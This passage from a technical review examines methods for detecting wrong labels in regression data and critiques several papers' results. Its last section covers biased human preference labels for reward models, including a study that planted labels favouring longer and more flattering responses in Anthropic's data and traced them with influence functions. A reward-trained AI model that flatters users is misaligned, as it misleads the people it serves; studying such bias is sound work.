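4. Repeat for other values of k, up to the largest share of wrong labels that seems plausible, usually no more than 20%.
5. Keep the k that gives the best fit.

The measure of fit is R², which is 1 minus the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the average label. The example from the first section, with points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 8), shows why step 3 includes the removed examples. When each point is predicted from a line through the origin fitted to the other three, the squared errors add up to 23.0 and R² is 0.21. After (4, 8) is removed, the line predicts the other three points perfectly and misses (4, 8) by 4. The squared errors on all four points then add up to 16, and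 R² rises to 0.45.

Removing (3, 3) as well leaves R² at 0.45, so further removal brings no gain. If the remaining points were noisy, removing more would usually lower R², because the model would have less data to fit. If R² were measured only on the remaining examples, it would tend to keep rising, and the procedure would favour the largest k available.

The example also shows that the best k can be much too large when the relationship is simple, because removing correct examples then does almost no harm.

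For each value of k, filtering requires one model fit for the predictions, one for the second model and one for each bootstrap sample. With 50 bootstrap samples and five values of k, that makes 260 fits.

### How many of the removed labels were wrong

Zhou and colleagues first tested the filter on simulated datasets of 200 examples, with 10% of the labels wrong and the same branching outcomes as before. It removed between 10% and 13% of the examples, close to the right number. From the published shares of wrong labels before and after filtering, one can work out how many of the right ones it removed:

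| Size of each error | Recall, plain residual | Precision, plain residual | Recall, S₁ | Precision, S₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 15% | 28% | 22% |
| 2 | 38% | 34% | 46% | 40% |
| 3 | 53% | 50% | 53% | 53% |

S₁ has an advantage for small and medium errors, but even with the largest errors, nearly half of the labels removed were correct. Estimating how many labels are wrong is easier than identifying which ones are wrong.

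On the five benchmark datasets, Zhou and colleagues compared their filter with RANSAC, a method from 1981 that fits models to random subsets of the data and discards the points that the best one fits poorly. They ran RANSAC with the default settings of a standard software package, which could not handle the Wikipedia data. The same arithmetic gives:

| Dataset | Removed by filter with S₁ | Precision | Recall | Removed by RANSAC | Precision | Recall |
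|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air CO | 7% | 8% | 11% | 2% | 16% | 6% |
| Metaphor | 18% | 9% | 25% | 44% | 9% | 58% |
| Stack | 5% | 82% | 35% | 72% | 16% | 99% |
| Wiki | 24% | 56% | 58% | – | – | – |
| Telomere | 18% | 26% | 99% | 1% | 82% | 11% |

The filter is clearly useful on the two politeness datasets. On the telomere data it finds nearly every error but removes about three correct labels for each wrong one, as expected when the relationship is simple. On the carbon monoxide and metaphor datasets it is little better than deleting examples at random, which would give precisions of 5% and 7%.

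RANSAC discarded almost three quarters of the Stack Exchange data, which is far too much for an audit. Tuning its threshold might have helped, so the comparison mainly shows that the default settings are unsafe.

After filtering, S₁ beat the plain residual on only three of the five datasets, and by small margins. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.68 against the residual's 0.65 on Stack, 0.64 against 0.60 on Wiki and 0.83 against 0.78 on Telomere. The two tied at 0.09 on the metaphors, and the residual led by 0.08 to 0.07 on carbon monoxide. The large gains on those last two datasets therefore depended on having true labels to train on. The paper also reports that S₁ ranked a wrong metaphor label above a correct one 94% of the time. That can't be right, because at this error rate it would imply an area of at least 0.3 rather than 0.09, so the 94% is probably a misprint.

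The plain residual also matched or beat all five alternatives in a separate comparison without filtering. It averaged 0.42 over all the datasets and models. Dividing the residual by the size of the label gave 0.36, and sorting the labels into ten classes and applying a method for finding wrong class labels gave 0.31. The one alternative that matched the residual scores a label by how isolated it is on a plot of residuals against labels.

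Zhou and colleagues also report that filtering with S₁ halves the prediction error on the carbon monoxide data, although more than nine in ten of the labels it removed were correct. But they appear to compare error on the original data with error on the filtered data. If so, part of the fall must come from leaving out the examples that were hardest to predict, which is the mistake their own filter avoids. Since they have the true labels, they could have measured each model's error against those instead.

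### When the calibration data contain errors too

Conformal methods compare a label's score with the scores of a separate calibration set. If only 1% of the calibration examples have a higher score, the label gets a p-value of about 0.01. The methods then use a standard correction for testing many labels at once to select which to flag, with a target of at most 10% false alarms among the flagged labels.

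In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, this worked well when the training and calibration labels were clean. For errors of size 3, the conformal test found 72% of the wrong labels with S₁ and 30% with the plain residual. The false alarm rates were slightly above target, at 13% and 16%. For errors of size 2, the test found 38% with S₁ and 8% with the plain residual.

When 10% of the training and calibration labels were wrong as well, no score found more than 6% of the errors. About 20 of the 200 calibration labels were then wrong, so about ten calibration examples score higher than a typical wrong test label, giving it a p-value of about 0.05. The correction requires p-values of 0.01 or less to flag 20 of the 200 test labels. Finding the errors therefore requires a calibration set with cleaner labels than the test set, which isn't available when auditing a single faulty dataset.

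### Errors that similar examples share

All these methods look for labels that disagree with the labels of similar examples, so they miss errors that similar examples share. Suppose the true carbon monoxide level on hot days is 2, but heat makes some of the sensors read 3. A model that predicts the average reading for hot days gives these results:

| Hot-day readings that are wrong | Prediction | Residual of a wrong label | Residual of a correct label |
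|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 0.0 | – |

Once more than half of the readings are wrong, the correct ones look more suspicious than the wrong ones, and when all are wrong, none look suspicious. Filtering makes this worse because it measures fit on the recorded labels, and a model that reproduces the sensor's fault will fit those labels better than one that predicts the true level.

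The carbon monoxide sensor is known to drift. Drift of this kind may explain why the filter did so badly on that data, and why a model trained on the reference analyser exposed many more of the errors. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical procedure can detect systematically biased errors. Finding them requires comparing a few readings with those from a better instrument.

They also assume that the inputs are correct. If a clerk enters a house's floor area as 800 square metres instead of 80, the model will predict far too high a price, and the audit will flag the recorded price as suspect even though it is right.

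Giving each label its own noise level doesn't remove the problem of shared errors. *Detecting Label Noise via Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation* (Tang, Zhu and de Jong, 2021) estimates these levels with Gaussian process regression, which predicts each label from those of similar examples and attaches a standard deviation to the prediction. The method starts with a guess at every label's noise variance. In each round, it predicts every label from the others, divides the prediction error by its standard deviation, and multiplies the label's noise variance by the square of that ratio. A label that is off by two standard deviations has its variance quadrupled, so it has less influence on the next round's predictions, while one that is off by half a standard deviation has its variance cut to a quarter.

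This differs from σ in the veracity scores, which depends only on the inputs, so a wrong label and a correct one with identical inputs have the same σ. In small synthetic tests, Tang and colleagues recovered the underlying curves well even with 20 of 30 labels contaminated, or 33 of 50. But their model assumes that the errors are independent and average to zero. When errors are scattered on both sides of the truth, the neighbours of a bad label still indicate roughly the right value, but they don't when all the labels are too high.

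### Training a model despite wrong numbers

Some researchers focus less on finding each wrong label and more on training an accurate model despite the errors. *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConFrag, which selects examples whose labels look clean and trains a regression model on them.

ConFrag turns part of the regression into classification. To estimate ages between 0 and 80 from photographs, for example, it divides the range into four 20-year fragments and pairs distant ones, the first with the third and the second with the fourth. For each pair, it trains a network to tell the two fragments apart, which is much easier than predicting an exact age. If a photograph of a 70-year-old is labelled 25, the label puts it in the second fragment, but the network for the second and fourth fragments should place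 it in the fourth, and ConFrag will probably reject the label.

A second check requires a neighbouring fragment to win its own contest. With four fragments, only those at the ends of the range can fail this check, because a middle fragment's two neighbours are paired with each other and one of them always wins. Leaving the check out still increased the error in one test, from 12.6% above that of a model trained on clean labels to 17.0% above it.

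Kim and colleagues compared ConFrag with fourteen other methods, mostly on data with deliberately added errors. On one face dataset with random errors in 40% of the labels, ordinary training produced a prediction error 32% higher than training on clean labels did. ConFrag reduced this excess to 12.6%, and the best other method reduced it to 21.5%.

Only one of their datasets had naturally occurring errors, in ages collected automatically from the web. On that dataset, ConFrag reduced prediction error by 3.1% compared with ordinary training, but four of the other methods reduced it more, the best of them by 5.3%. A version of ConFrag that trains two regression networks together, each choosing examples for the other, reduced it by 8.9%. The claim that both versions performed best in every experiment is therefore too strong.

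Kim and colleagues also propose the error residual ratio, a measure of cleaning that suits regression. It divides the average error of the labels kept by the average error of all the labels. If the ages in a dataset are off by 8 years on average and the ages kept are off by 2, the ratio is 0.25. Unlike precision and recall, it needs no cut-off between a wrong label and a slightly inaccurate one. It should be read together with the share of labels kept, since keeping only a handful of perfect labels would give a ratio of zero.

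Four wide fragments can't reveal small errors. If a 38-year-old is labelled as 25, both ages fall in the second fragment, so ConFrag is unlikely to reject the label. Guo and colleagues designed their method, GRAIN, to treat small and large errors differently. It keeps a running estimate of each true label, which starts at the recorded label and moves towards the model's prediction during training. A threshold, τ, based on the typical gap between the recorded labels and these estimates, separates small errors from large ones.

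The idea behind the threshold comes from rewriting the Huber loss, with τ as the point where the penalty becomes linear. For a deviation ν between label and prediction, the loss equals the smallest value of

½ξ² + τ|ν − ξ|

over all possible corrections ξ. With τ = 5 and a deviation of 3, the best correction is 3, and the whole deviation counts as a small error. With a deviation of 12, the best correction is 5, which leaves 7 unexplained. GRAIN trains a small additional network to estimate these corrections, and never lets them exceed τ. For larger errors it stops relying on the exact number. It groups the labels into bins and trains the network to represent examples from neighbouring bins similarly and those from more distant bins differently, so that a badly wrong label still has to fit into a sensible ordering.

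On face ages with planted errors, GRAIN with extra image augmentation had an average error of 6.8 to 7.4 years, depending on the amount of noise, against 7.4 to 8.0 for the best competing methods. The competing methods didn't use the extra augmentation, which may account for part of the gain. On bone ages estimated from X-rays, with naturally occurring errors, GRAIN without the extra augmentation had an average error of 12.85 months, against 13.12 for the best competitor. That gap is about the size of the variation between training runs. The reference labels also come from a different collection of X-rays, so the result reflects both label noise and differences between the collections.

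Guo and colleagues cite ConFrag but don't include it in their comparison. The two papers also prepare their data and add artificial errors differently, so it isn't clear which method is better. GRAIN assumes that errors average to zero, which is doubtful for another of its datasets, where the recorded label is how old a person looks and the true label is their real age. If people consistently underestimate the age of faces with smooth skin, the model can learn the same bias from the photographs.

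The veracity scores are practical for an audit because they work with any regression model, including boosted trees, and produce a ranked list that someone can check against the original records. ConFrag gives each label a probability of being clean, which could also be used to rank labels, but it needs neural networks and enough data to train several of them. GRAIN's estimated corrections could also point to suspicious labels, but it caps them at τ, so they can't distinguish large errors from very large ones.

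## Prostate cancer records from two countries: scoring examples during training

Veracity scores identify labels that fit the rest of their dataset badly. But an accurate record can still be a poor guide to the patients a clinic will use the model for. Seedat and colleagues studied this problem by trying to predict levels of PSA (prostate-specific antigen, a substance in the blood that helps to predict deaths from prostate cancer) in British prostate cancer patients. They had about 20,000 records of American patients, and assumed that a developer would have only a few British ones.

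Such a developer could train on the US records, on the few UK records, or on both. Seedat and colleagues' method, TRIAGE, instead uses the UK records to select US records, then trains a model on the selected records. The table gives the mean squared error on other UK patients, with PSA on a normalised scale.

| UK records available | US data filtered by TRIAGE | All US data | UK records alone | All US data plus UK records | US data filtered by residual |
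|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.051 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.060 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.055 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| 200 | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.055 |
| 300 | 0.045 | 0.064 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.055 |
| 500 | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.057 |

With only ten UK records, filtering the US data lowers the error by a fifth compared with using all of it. With 300 or more UK records, training on the UK data alone works better. The comparison omits a natural option, training on the retained US records and the UK records together.

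Adding 500 UK records to the US data lowers the error from 0.064 to 0.042, although they make up only 2.4% of the total. The model can probably tell the two groups apart to some extent, because so few records could hardly change the predictions for UK patients if the groups had similar inputs. Adding the patient's country as an input might therefore achieve much of what filtering does without deleting any records, although probably not with only ten UK records.

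### Where a label falls among the calibration results

The UK records form a calibration set, which plays no part in training the model that scores the US records. TRIAGE scores a US record in six steps:

1. Train the model on the US records.
2. Predict the label of each calibration record and calculate its residual.
3. For any inputs x, estimate a local scale, σ(x), from the residuals of the calibration records with the most similar inputs. It is large where the model predicts badly.
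4. Divide each calibration residual by the scale at that record, and sort the results. These are the calibration scores, α₁ to α_q, where q is the number of calibration records.
5. For a US record with prediction f(x), calculate the q values f(x) + αᵢσ(x).
6. Count how many of these values lie below the recorded label. If i of them do, the score is (i + ½) / (q + 1).

The paper describes the scale in step 3 as an average of residuals. It has to be an average of their absolute values, because positive and negative residuals could otherwise cancel out and give a scale of zero. The paper's formula has a number τ between 0 and 1 where step 6 has ½.

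Suppose there are nine calibration scores, spaced 0.5 apart from −2 to 2. For a record with a prediction of 10 and a scale of 2, step 5 gives the whole numbers from 6 to 14. A recorded label of 13.5 falls between the eighth value, 13, and the ninth, 14, so the record's score is 8.5/10, or 0.85.

Repeating the count for every possible label gives a conformal predictive distribution. It turns the model's single prediction into an estimated probability that the outcome is at or below any given value. The distribution is wider for records with a larger scale, so their labels have to be further from the prediction to get an extreme score. The probabilities are reliable with any model if the record and the calibration records are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same population in no particular order.

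### A problem in the definition

The paper defines the score as P(y ≤ f(x)), the probability that the outcome is at most the model's prediction. Taken literally, this means evaluating the distribution at the prediction, which gives every record the same score regardless of its recorded label. A value in step 5 lies below f(x) exactly when its calibration score is negative, and the calibration scores are the same for every US record. In the example, four of the nine calibration scores are negative and one is zero, so every record scores 0.5.

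Evaluating the distribution at the recorded label, as in step 6, solves the problem and fits the group names that Seedat and colleagues use. They call an example with a high score "under-estimated". A label of 13.5 is higher than most of the outcomes expected from the calibration results, so the prediction of 10 looks like an underestimate. Taken literally, the paper's definition would imply the opposite, because a high probability that the outcome lies below the prediction suggests that the prediction is too high.

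Seedat, Crabbe and colleagues explain in their code's README how to run TRIAGE with several kinds of model, but they do not specify whether the software evaluates the distribution at the labels or the predictions. Users can check by comparing different records' scores at one stage of training. If the scores hardly differ, the software is using the predictions.

### One score for each stage of training

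Neural networks tend to learn common patterns first and memorise odd examples later, so a wrong label may stand out early in training even if the final model fits it well. TRIAGE therefore repeats the calculation at every checkpoint. It also recalculates the calibration residuals each time, so that the training examples do not all look under-estimated when an early model predicts too low for everyone.

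Two numbers then summarise each example: the mean of its scores over the checkpoints, which the paper calls confidence, and their standard deviation, which it calls variability. An example counts as under-estimated if its mean is at least 0.75 and its variability is below a chosen percentile of the variability in the training data. It counts as over-estimated if its mean is at most 0.25 and its variability is below the same percentile. All the others count as well-estimated, and TRIAGE keeps only those. Four invented examples with five checkpoints show how this works:

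| Scores at the five checkpoints | Mean | Standard deviation | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.05 | Under-estimated |
| 0.05, 0.15, 0.15, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.05 | Over-estimated |
| 0.95, 0.75, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.22 | Well-estimated |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.85, 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Depends on the percentile |

The last row could be a wrong label that the model memorises late in training. Its final score of 0.55 looks ordinary, but its mean is high. Whether TRIAGE removes it depends on the limit for variability, because late memorisation also makes the scores vary more. According to the paper's *Appendix*, examples with an extreme mean and very high variability do not occur in practice.

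Sorting examples by how a model fits them during training is a form of data characterisation that began with classifiers. Data Maps, which Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the probability that a classifier gives to the recorded label. Examples are easy if this probability stays high, hard if it stays low, and ambiguous if it fluctuates. Most regression models give no such probability. Even a predictive distribution would not be enough by itself to apply Data Maps, because the probability of any exact value of a continuous quantity is zero.

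Data Maps uses the probability the model gives to an example's label, while TRIAGE uses the probability of an outcome at or below that label. Both take the mean and standard deviation over training, but the best possible mean is 1 in Data Maps and 0.5 in TRIAGE. In TRIAGE, a mean near 0 indicates that the label is too low for the model, and a mean near 1 indicates that it is too high.

TRIAGE works with any model that has checkpoints. Seedat and colleagues used XGBoost for the prostate data. A boosted model like this has a checkpoint after each tree, so an auditor can apply TRIAGE even after training has finished. Scoring 100,000 examples takes less than two minutes.

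The thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 are strict. If a new record comes from the same population as the calibration set, its score at any one checkpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so half of such records would score outside the middle range even if every label were correct. In practice the share is smaller because the model fits its own training examples more closely than the calibration records, averaging over checkpoints pulls the scores towards the middle, and the limit on variability spares some examples. Even so, TRIAGE kept only 38% to 60% of the examples when Seedat and colleagues applied it to 18 artificially generated datasets. An auditor looking for wrong labels would rarely want to discard that much. The thresholds are adjustable, and Seedat and colleagues justify the default in the *Appendix* by noting that it lies midway along the curve of how much data each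 threshold keeps, which is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

### How TRIAGE compares with residuals

TRIAGE scores are consistent from one model to another. Seedat and colleagues trained neural networks with different numbers of layers and units, different designs and different training algorithms, all to a similar level of performance, and compared how they ranked the training examples. Over ten datasets, the average rank correlation between two networks was 0.91. They also found that two kinds of boosted trees, XGBoost and CatBoost, gave similar rankings, with correlations from 0.77 on bicycle rentals to 0.97 on the prostate data.

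Plain residuals were almost as consistent, so this result gives little reason to prefer TRIAGE. Consistency also doesn't show that the rankings are right, because two models can both flag a correct label as wrong.

Seedat and colleagues argue that TRIAGE nevertheless adds information. When they divided the training examples into three equal groups by each score, about 77% of the examples fell into corresponding groups, compared with the third one would expect by chance. They also show that examples with the same size of error can have very different TRIAGE scores, and attribute this to the training dynamics, meaning the way the scores develop over the checkpoints. But such differences also arise at a single checkpoint, as the nine calibration scores from the earlier example show:

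| Label minus prediction | Local scale | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.65 |
| −3.5 | 2 | 0.15 |

All three examples have an error of 3.5. Their scores differ because TRIAGE accounts for the error's direction and the local scale, neither of which requires a training history. Comparing the final checkpoint's score with the average over all checkpoints would show what the history adds, but the paper only compares TRIAGE with plain residuals.

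A filtering experiment gives better evidence that the scores are useful, whichever part of them is responsible. Seedat and colleagues ranked the training examples from easiest to hardest by residual, by loss and by two scores based on gradients. They trained models on growing shares of each ranking, starting with the easiest examples. Test error fell until the models had about half of the examples, then levelled off. Keeping only the well-estimated examples in each share lowered the error further. Keeping fewer examples from the same ranking would not have done this, since smaller shares gave equal or larger errors.

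The comparison with residuals is less informative in the prostate experiment. As the paper describes it, the residual filter fits a model to the UK records and drops the US records that this model predicts badly. A model fitted to ten records is poor, which may be why this filter did no better than keeping all the US data. TRIAGE scores the US records with a model trained on all 20,000 of them, so the experiment doesn't show how a residual filter would perform with that model.

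With 20 or more UK records in the calibration set, TRIAGE had a lower error than all six of the filters based on models of the UK records. With ten, a filter based on a Gaussian process had the same error as TRIAGE, 0.051, so the paper slightly overstates the result when it says that TRIAGE beats all six at every size. The appendix also compares TRIAGE with Data Shapley, which was too slow to run on all the US data. On a sample of 5,000 US records, TRIAGE had the lower error for six of the eight calibration sizes and was about 600 times faster.

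### Why TRIAGE removed correct records

US patients usually had more advanced cancer and higher PSA than UK patients, and Seedat and colleagues report that TRIAGE filtered out mainly such records. It also removed many patients on hormone therapy, which was more common in the US. According to the appendix, these patients were under-estimated, which would make sense if their recorded PSA was higher than the model predicted.

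Nothing in the paper suggests that these PSA readings were wrong. A US record can get an extreme score just because the calibration patients differ from the US patients. Suppose the US model tends to predict too high for UK patients, so that the nine calibration scores run from −3 to 1 instead of from −2 to 2. For a US record with a prediction of 10 and a scale of 2, the values in step 5 run from 4 to 12 instead of from 6 to 14. The score for a label of 11.5 rises from 0.65 to 0.85. If the score stays there during training, TRIAGE will remove the record, even though its label and prediction haven't changed.

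When the calibration records come from another country, they are not exchangeable with the training records, so the score is not a reliable probability. It is better understood as a measure of how typical the US label would be among UK patients, which is a sensible basis for choosing training data for a UK clinic. Removing the flagged records lowered the error on UK patients, so as a group they were harmful for that purpose. A US clinic that calibrated TRIAGE with its own patients might keep many of the same records, and would probably need them.

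Seedat and colleagues came closest to testing TRIAGE on wrong labels in a simulation in the *Appendix*, where they generated data from a linear model and corrupted a growing share of the labels. Filtering with TRIAGE gave a lower prediction error than a baseline that used residuals, and combining TRIAGE with the Huber loss worked better than either alone. They attribute the method's stability to the clean calibration set. This agrees with the conformal tests by Zhou and colleagues, which found few wrong labels once the training and calibration labels both contained errors. But the simulation measures only prediction error, so it doesn't show how many of the corrupted labels TRIAGE found or how many correct ones it discarded.

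### Patients with the highest PSA

Filtering out unusual patients may make the model worse for similar patients in the UK. Seedat and colleagues reply that TRIAGE still performs well on minority groups and on rare, extreme outcomes, thanks to the calibration set. The *Appendix* gives separate errors for several groups, shown here for ten UK records:

| UK patients | US data filtered by TRIAGE | All US data | Only the removed US records | UK records alone |
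|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, about 75% | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.090 | 0.055 |
| Younger, about 25% | 0.028 | 0.115 | 0.143 | 0.036 |
| Lower PSA, 97% | 0.028 | 0.080 | 0.099 | 0.040 |
| Highest PSA, 3% | 0.574 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.475 |

The reply holds for younger patients, for whom TRIAGE cuts prediction error by about three quarters compared with using all the US data. Training on UK records alone does almost as well for them, and matches TRIAGE once there are 20 to 30 records. For older patients, the residual filter does slightly better than TRIAGE at every calibration size, but it does far worse for younger patients.

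The reply fails for the 3% of patients with the highest PSA, those above 0.75 on the normalised scale. Filtering raises their mean squared error from 0.315 to 0.574, and their share of the total squared error from about a tenth to nearly two fifths. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, their typical error after filtering is about 0.76, so the model must predict low values for most of them. Since high PSA is a warning sign, a clinic might care more about these patients than about a small improvement for everyone else.

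The thresholds are a more likely cause of the error than having too few UK records to represent these patients. Ten random UK records would include none of them about three times in four, but the error was still 0.621 with 500 records, which would include about 15. If a label would be among the highest 3% of outcomes for similar patients, its score is about 0.97 or more, however large and representative the calibration set is. TRIAGE will remove such a record unless the patient's inputs already explain the high PSA.

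The appendix acknowledges that the removed records give the best results for these patients, and recommends training a separate model on those records. That model has an error of 0.272, somewhat lower than the 0.315 from training on all the US data. But the developer would then have to choose a model for each new patient without knowing the patient's PSA level, which defines the group and is what the model is supposed to predict. Cancer stage or other inputs might help identify some of these patients in advance, but the experiment selected them by their actual PSA.

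The same tables also weaken the case for filtering over using the UK data alone. With ten UK records, the overall error in these runs was 0.038 after filtering, 0.085 with all the US data and 0.050 with the UK records alone. With 40 UK records, using them alone matched filtering, and with 200 it was clearly better. In the main results, it took about 200 UK records to match filtering.

The appendix has a more encouraging result on fairness. Seedat and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in American communities and compared the predictions for communities where most residents identify as Black with those for the others. One of their three fairness measures, a ratio with an accepted range of 0.8 to 1.25, was 1.29 without filtering. Filtering with TRIAGE lowered it to 1.21 and slightly reduced the average error, from 0.0554 to 0.0528. Training on the full data together with the calibration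 examples reduced the error further, to 0.0467, but left the ratio at 1.27. A calibration set can therefore help a group that the training data serve badly, if the developer chooses it with that group in mind.

Seedat and colleagues say that the calibration set should be as representative as possible. They suggest that in high-stakes settings, an expert could review the flagged examples before anyone removes them. A doctor could easily recognise that a high PSA reading is plausible in a patient with advanced cancer. Deciding whether to keep that patient's record when training a UK model is harder, and depends on which errors matter most to the clinic.

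### Judging whole datasets and new inputs

Seedat and colleagues also use the share of well-estimated examples to compare datasets. They used two generators, CTGAN and TVAE, to make two artificial versions of each of nine real datasets, and trained a model on each version. They argue that the version from which TRIAGE keeps more examples will give better predictions on real data. That was true for eight of the nine. The exception was an antibiotics dataset, where TRIAGE kept 48% of the TVAE version and 41% of the CTGAN version, but the CTGAN version gave the lower error, 0.05 against 0.08. TRIAGE kept a larger share of the TVAE version every time, so always choosing TVAE would have been right just as often. The experiment therefore can't show whether the share would help choose between datasets when neither generator is usually better.

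Seedat and colleagues added inputs to a boosted model one at a time, from the least to the most strongly correlated with the label, and found that the share of well-estimated examples grew. They propose using this share to judge whether a new input is worth collecting. This could help in an audit, because a label that looks wrong may be easy to explain once the model has the missing input.

The share of well-estimated examples could have grown because the model had more inputs, even if the new inputs were useless. More inputs let a model fit its training examples more closely, while the calibration residuals shrink less, which moves the training examples' scores towards 0.5. Adding columns of random numbers to the same model would show how much of the growth comes from this effect.

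## Anthropic's preference labels: finding biased judgements

Developers who align language models usually can't check a label the way a doctor can repeat a doubtful PSA test, because each label is a person's opinion of a response. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published one of the best-known collections of these opinions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how crowdworkers talked with the company's language models, saw two possible responses at each step and chose the "more helpful and honest" one. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched these labels for biases toward long responses and toward flattering ones.

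### From judgements to a reward model

A reward model can learn from ratings or from comparisons. If people rate each response separately, for example from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, the reward model is an ordinary least-squares regression on the ratings. If people only choose the better of two responses, there is no number for the model to predict, so the developer needs a formula that turns the model's scores for the two responses into a prediction about the choice.

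The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

This is a logistic regression on the difference between the two scores. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected),

which falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. Suppose the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model gives A an 82% chance of being the one a person prefers.

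| Recorded choice | Probability the model gave it | Loss | Pull on the score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.82 |

The last column is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the difference. It equals 1 minus the probability of the recorded choice and corresponds to the residual in least squares. If someone records B by mistake, the derivative is 4.5 times as large as it would be with the right label, and it has the opposite sign. Its size can never exceed 1, so a wrong choice is less dangerous than a wildly wrong number in least squares.

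*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on the same prompts and responses, which annotators had both rated and chosen between. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 and the standard Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", raised the Bradley-Terry score to 92.7. Starting this version from the trained regression model raised the score to 93.7, so the two kinds of label seem to complement each other. One reason may be that choices can separate responses with equal ratings. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with the same helpfulness rating.

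Regression has a clearer lead in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), which repeats the comparison with many starting models. But the strength-weighted Bradley-Terry loss remains in use, for example in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Anthropic's published data record only which response was preferred, so Min and colleagues had to audit a Bradley-Terry model.

### Two votes that change a ranking

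The Bradley-Terry model can also rank language models. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena enter a prompt, read responses from two language models and vote for the better one. The site uses all the votes to fit one score for each model. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched 57,477 of these votes with the method that had found the 15 influential households in the Mexican microcredit trial. Deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the data, changed the top model from one preview version of GPT-4 to another.

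The paper is inconsistent about which version originally ranked first. Deleting a model's losses raises its score, and the appendix shows that GPT-4-0125-preview lost both votes, so it must have moved from second place to first.

Both losses were to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. If a leading model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a loss has 19 times as much influence as a win, because its residual is −0.95 rather than 0.05. The paper's formula for a vote's influence contains an extra factor, p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. With this factor, such upsets would rank below votes between evenly matched models, so it is probably a misprint.

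One of the two voters had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for C++ projects to put on a CV. Huang and colleagues used a later model, GPT-5.1, to predict which response a typical user would have preferred, and it picked the GPT-4 response both times. That makes the votes unusual, but the voters may have meant them.

The two versions of GPT-4 were also almost tied. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. When they first removed every vote involving the second-placed model, they had to delete 38 others to change the leader. In MT-bench, a smaller dataset in which mostly graduate students judged responses to 80 carefully designed questions, they had to delete 92 of the 3,355 votes to change the leader. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that treats models as tied when their confidence intervals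 overlap, and deleting 29 votes changed the group in first place.

These results concern a ranking, which has one parameter per language model and can change when two scores are very close. Huang and colleagues did not train a language model with and without the two votes, so the results don't show that two labels could noticeably change a model's behaviour.

### Planting biased labels in Anthropic's data

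Min and colleagues first tested whether influence functions could find biased labels that they had planted. They drew 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and selected 20% at random. In this sample, they reversed every label that favoured the shorter response, so that it favoured the longer one. This changed 6.56% of all the labels.

For flattery, they drew another 15,000 pairs from a later part of the data and asked two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to rate how flattering each response was from 1 to 5. They reversed 4.17% of the labels so that the more flattering response became the preferred one. On a sample of 100, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with those of two researchers. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other, with a correlation of 0.62.

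They then trained a reward model on each set, starting from Llama-3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. They built their reference data from held-out Anthropic pairs. The "Concise" set contains the 2,629 pairs whose preferred response was shorter, and the "Less Sycophantic" set contains the 171 pairs whose preferred response was less flattering. A training pair is suspect if the influence function predicts that giving it more weight would increase the loss on the relevant reference set.

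### Making the calculation affordable

The influence formula requires an inverse Hessian. Min and colleagues trained only a small set of additional parameters, a technique called low-rank adaptation, but this still left 42 million parameters and a Hessian with almost 2 × 10¹⁵ entries. They approximated its inverse with DataInf, a method that Kwon and colleagues published in 2024:

H⁻¹ ≈ (1/nλ) Σ (I − vvᵀ / (λ + vᵀv)).

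Here v is the gradient of one training pair's loss, the sum runs over all n pairs, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. Dividing each term by λ gives the exact inverse of the matrix vvᵀ + λI. The approximation therefore averages the inverses of these matrices, whereas the proper calculation inverts their average.

The difference can be large. With one parameter, λ = 1 and two training gradients of 1 and 3, the two matrices are the numbers 2 and 10. Their average is 6, whose inverse is 0.167, but the average of their inverses is 0.3. Here the error multiplies every influence score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change, but with many parameters the error varies by direction and can change the ranking.

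The advantage of DataInf is that it needs only dot products between gradients. Storing the gradients of 100,000 pairs would take 15.6 terabytes, so Min and colleagues compress each one from 42 million numbers to 65,536:

1. Shuffle the numbers in the gradient, using the same shuffle for every pair.
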